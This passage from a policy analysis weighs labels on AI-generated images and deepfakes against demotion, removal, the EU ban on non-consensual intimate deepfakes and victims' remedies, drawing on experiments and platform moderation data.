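The right to know is a strong argument for disclosure, but the experiments still matter. The right does little for people who overlook or misunderstand the notice. Disclosure also has drawbacks that the right has to justify, such as lower belief in true posts and lower engagement for honest creators. The Commission's guidelines also list reducing deception, manipulation and fraud among the purposes of the duties, and experiments can test whether labels achieve this.

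### Labels as a partial remedy

Small effects can matter when many people see a post. Judging by Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results, if a million people saw a false post with an AI image, a label would reduce the number who believed it by about 28,000. Adding the label also takes the platform little extra work once software has read the mark.

The main objection to labelling AI images is that it can also make real photographs with false captions more believable. Labelling more AI images would not fully solve this, since people may trust unlabelled pictures more when they think every AI image is labelled.

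Even so, the evidence on belief supports this position better than it supports abandoning labels or relying on them. Platforms could also make labels more useful without a new law by reading the marks that files already carry and showing every label on the post itself.

### Labels as false reassurance

Some harms do not depend on deception. If someone puts a woman's face into a pornographic video, she can be humiliated even when every viewer knows it is fake. Labeling the video would not correct any false belief in that case, and it could give platforms and officials an excuse to treat the problem as solved.

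EU lawmakers have accepted this point for sexual deepfakes. The Digital Omnibus describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and bans AI systems that produce it, instead of requiring a label. Under the Commission's guidelines, disclosure does not make an unlawful deepfake lawful.

The argument is weaker for anger and reputation. Fact-checks did not repair opinions of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, but they worked well in Dan's study, and no study has shown that AI labels generally fail on emotional content. One can reasonably doubt that a label protects a politician's reputation, but the experiments do not show that it can't.

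There is also little sign so far that labels have replaced stronger measures. The DSA requires platforms to report moderation decisions to a public database. Sekwenz shows in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that platforms filed about 153 million statements under the heading "synthetic media" from September 2023 to April 2026.

| Reported measure | Statements (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
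| Removal | 129.8 | 85% |
| Demotion, so that fewer people see the post | 19.1 | 12% |
| Label | 1.4 | 1% |

These numbers don't show how often platforms label AI content, since platforms may add many labels without reporting them here. Facebook and Instagram filed about 98% of the statements, and some of the posts may have broken rules unrelated to AI. Removal looked different in the audit, where only four of the 75 deepfakes had disappeared two to four weeks after the team collected them. Two of those four had carried labels.

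### Harm-based labels and limits on spread

A warning that content is misleading can have a larger effect than a notice about its origin, as the "Manipulated" label did in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment. Such warnings can also apply to real photographs with false captions. The AI Act requires deployers to disclose artificial origin, but it does not stop a platform from adding a warning about the claim.

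The drawback is that somebody has to judge the content, and platforms often make mistakes when they do this at scale. Sekwenz cites an analysis of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok in which 37.3% of the examined videos carried a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no warning. Creators need a way to appeal such errors, which adds more work.

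Demotion reduces a video's audience whether or not viewers notice or believe a label. If a platform halves a deepfake's audience and the remaining viewers react as before, it halves the total belief, anger and disgust the video causes. A label that half of viewers notice would remove about 32% of the video's influence on belief, even if it worked as well as Clark and Lewandowsky's warning. Demotion may therefore be better suited to hostile content, although none of the label experiments tested it. People who still see the video get no protection unless it also carries a label.

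A wrongly demoted post loses part of its audience, and its creator may struggle to contest the decision. The error could be serious if the post shows real police violence or a real attack. A label leaves such footage available for viewers to judge, so platforms need stronger evidence for demotion than for labelling.

### Removal, bans and remedies for victims

Removal prevents all later views of a particular copy, including those by people who would have known it was fake. It cannot reverse what earlier viewers felt, and the deepfakes already had a median of 160,000 views by the time of the audit. Removal also does the most harm to legitimate speech, because it can take down satire and news reports that show a fake to expose it. It is easiest to justify for material that is unlawful whether or not anyone believes it.

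The EU's new ban is meant to stop people from making some of that material. Since 2 December 2026, it has covered AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI content.

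Providers break the ban if they design a tool for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they have not taken reasonable precautions. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures or partly nude ones that reveal no intimate parts, although these can also humiliate someone. It may not apply to private individuals, since the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, which would leave them to criminal law. The ban is days old, and nobody has measured its effects.

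Remedies for victims address the injury directly. The Commission's guidelines refer to laws that protect people's images, voices and personal data, and anyone affected by an unlabelled deepfake can complain to the national authority. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can use such a right without showing that anyone was deceived.

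These remedies start only after the harm has begun, and the victim may have to find each copy and identify an anonymous maker. People can also abuse a fast takedown process. A politician could report a genuine recording as a deepfake, and a platform with two days to decide might remove it to be safe. That risk is smaller for intimate images than for recordings of politicians, because intimate images rarely have any value as public evidence.
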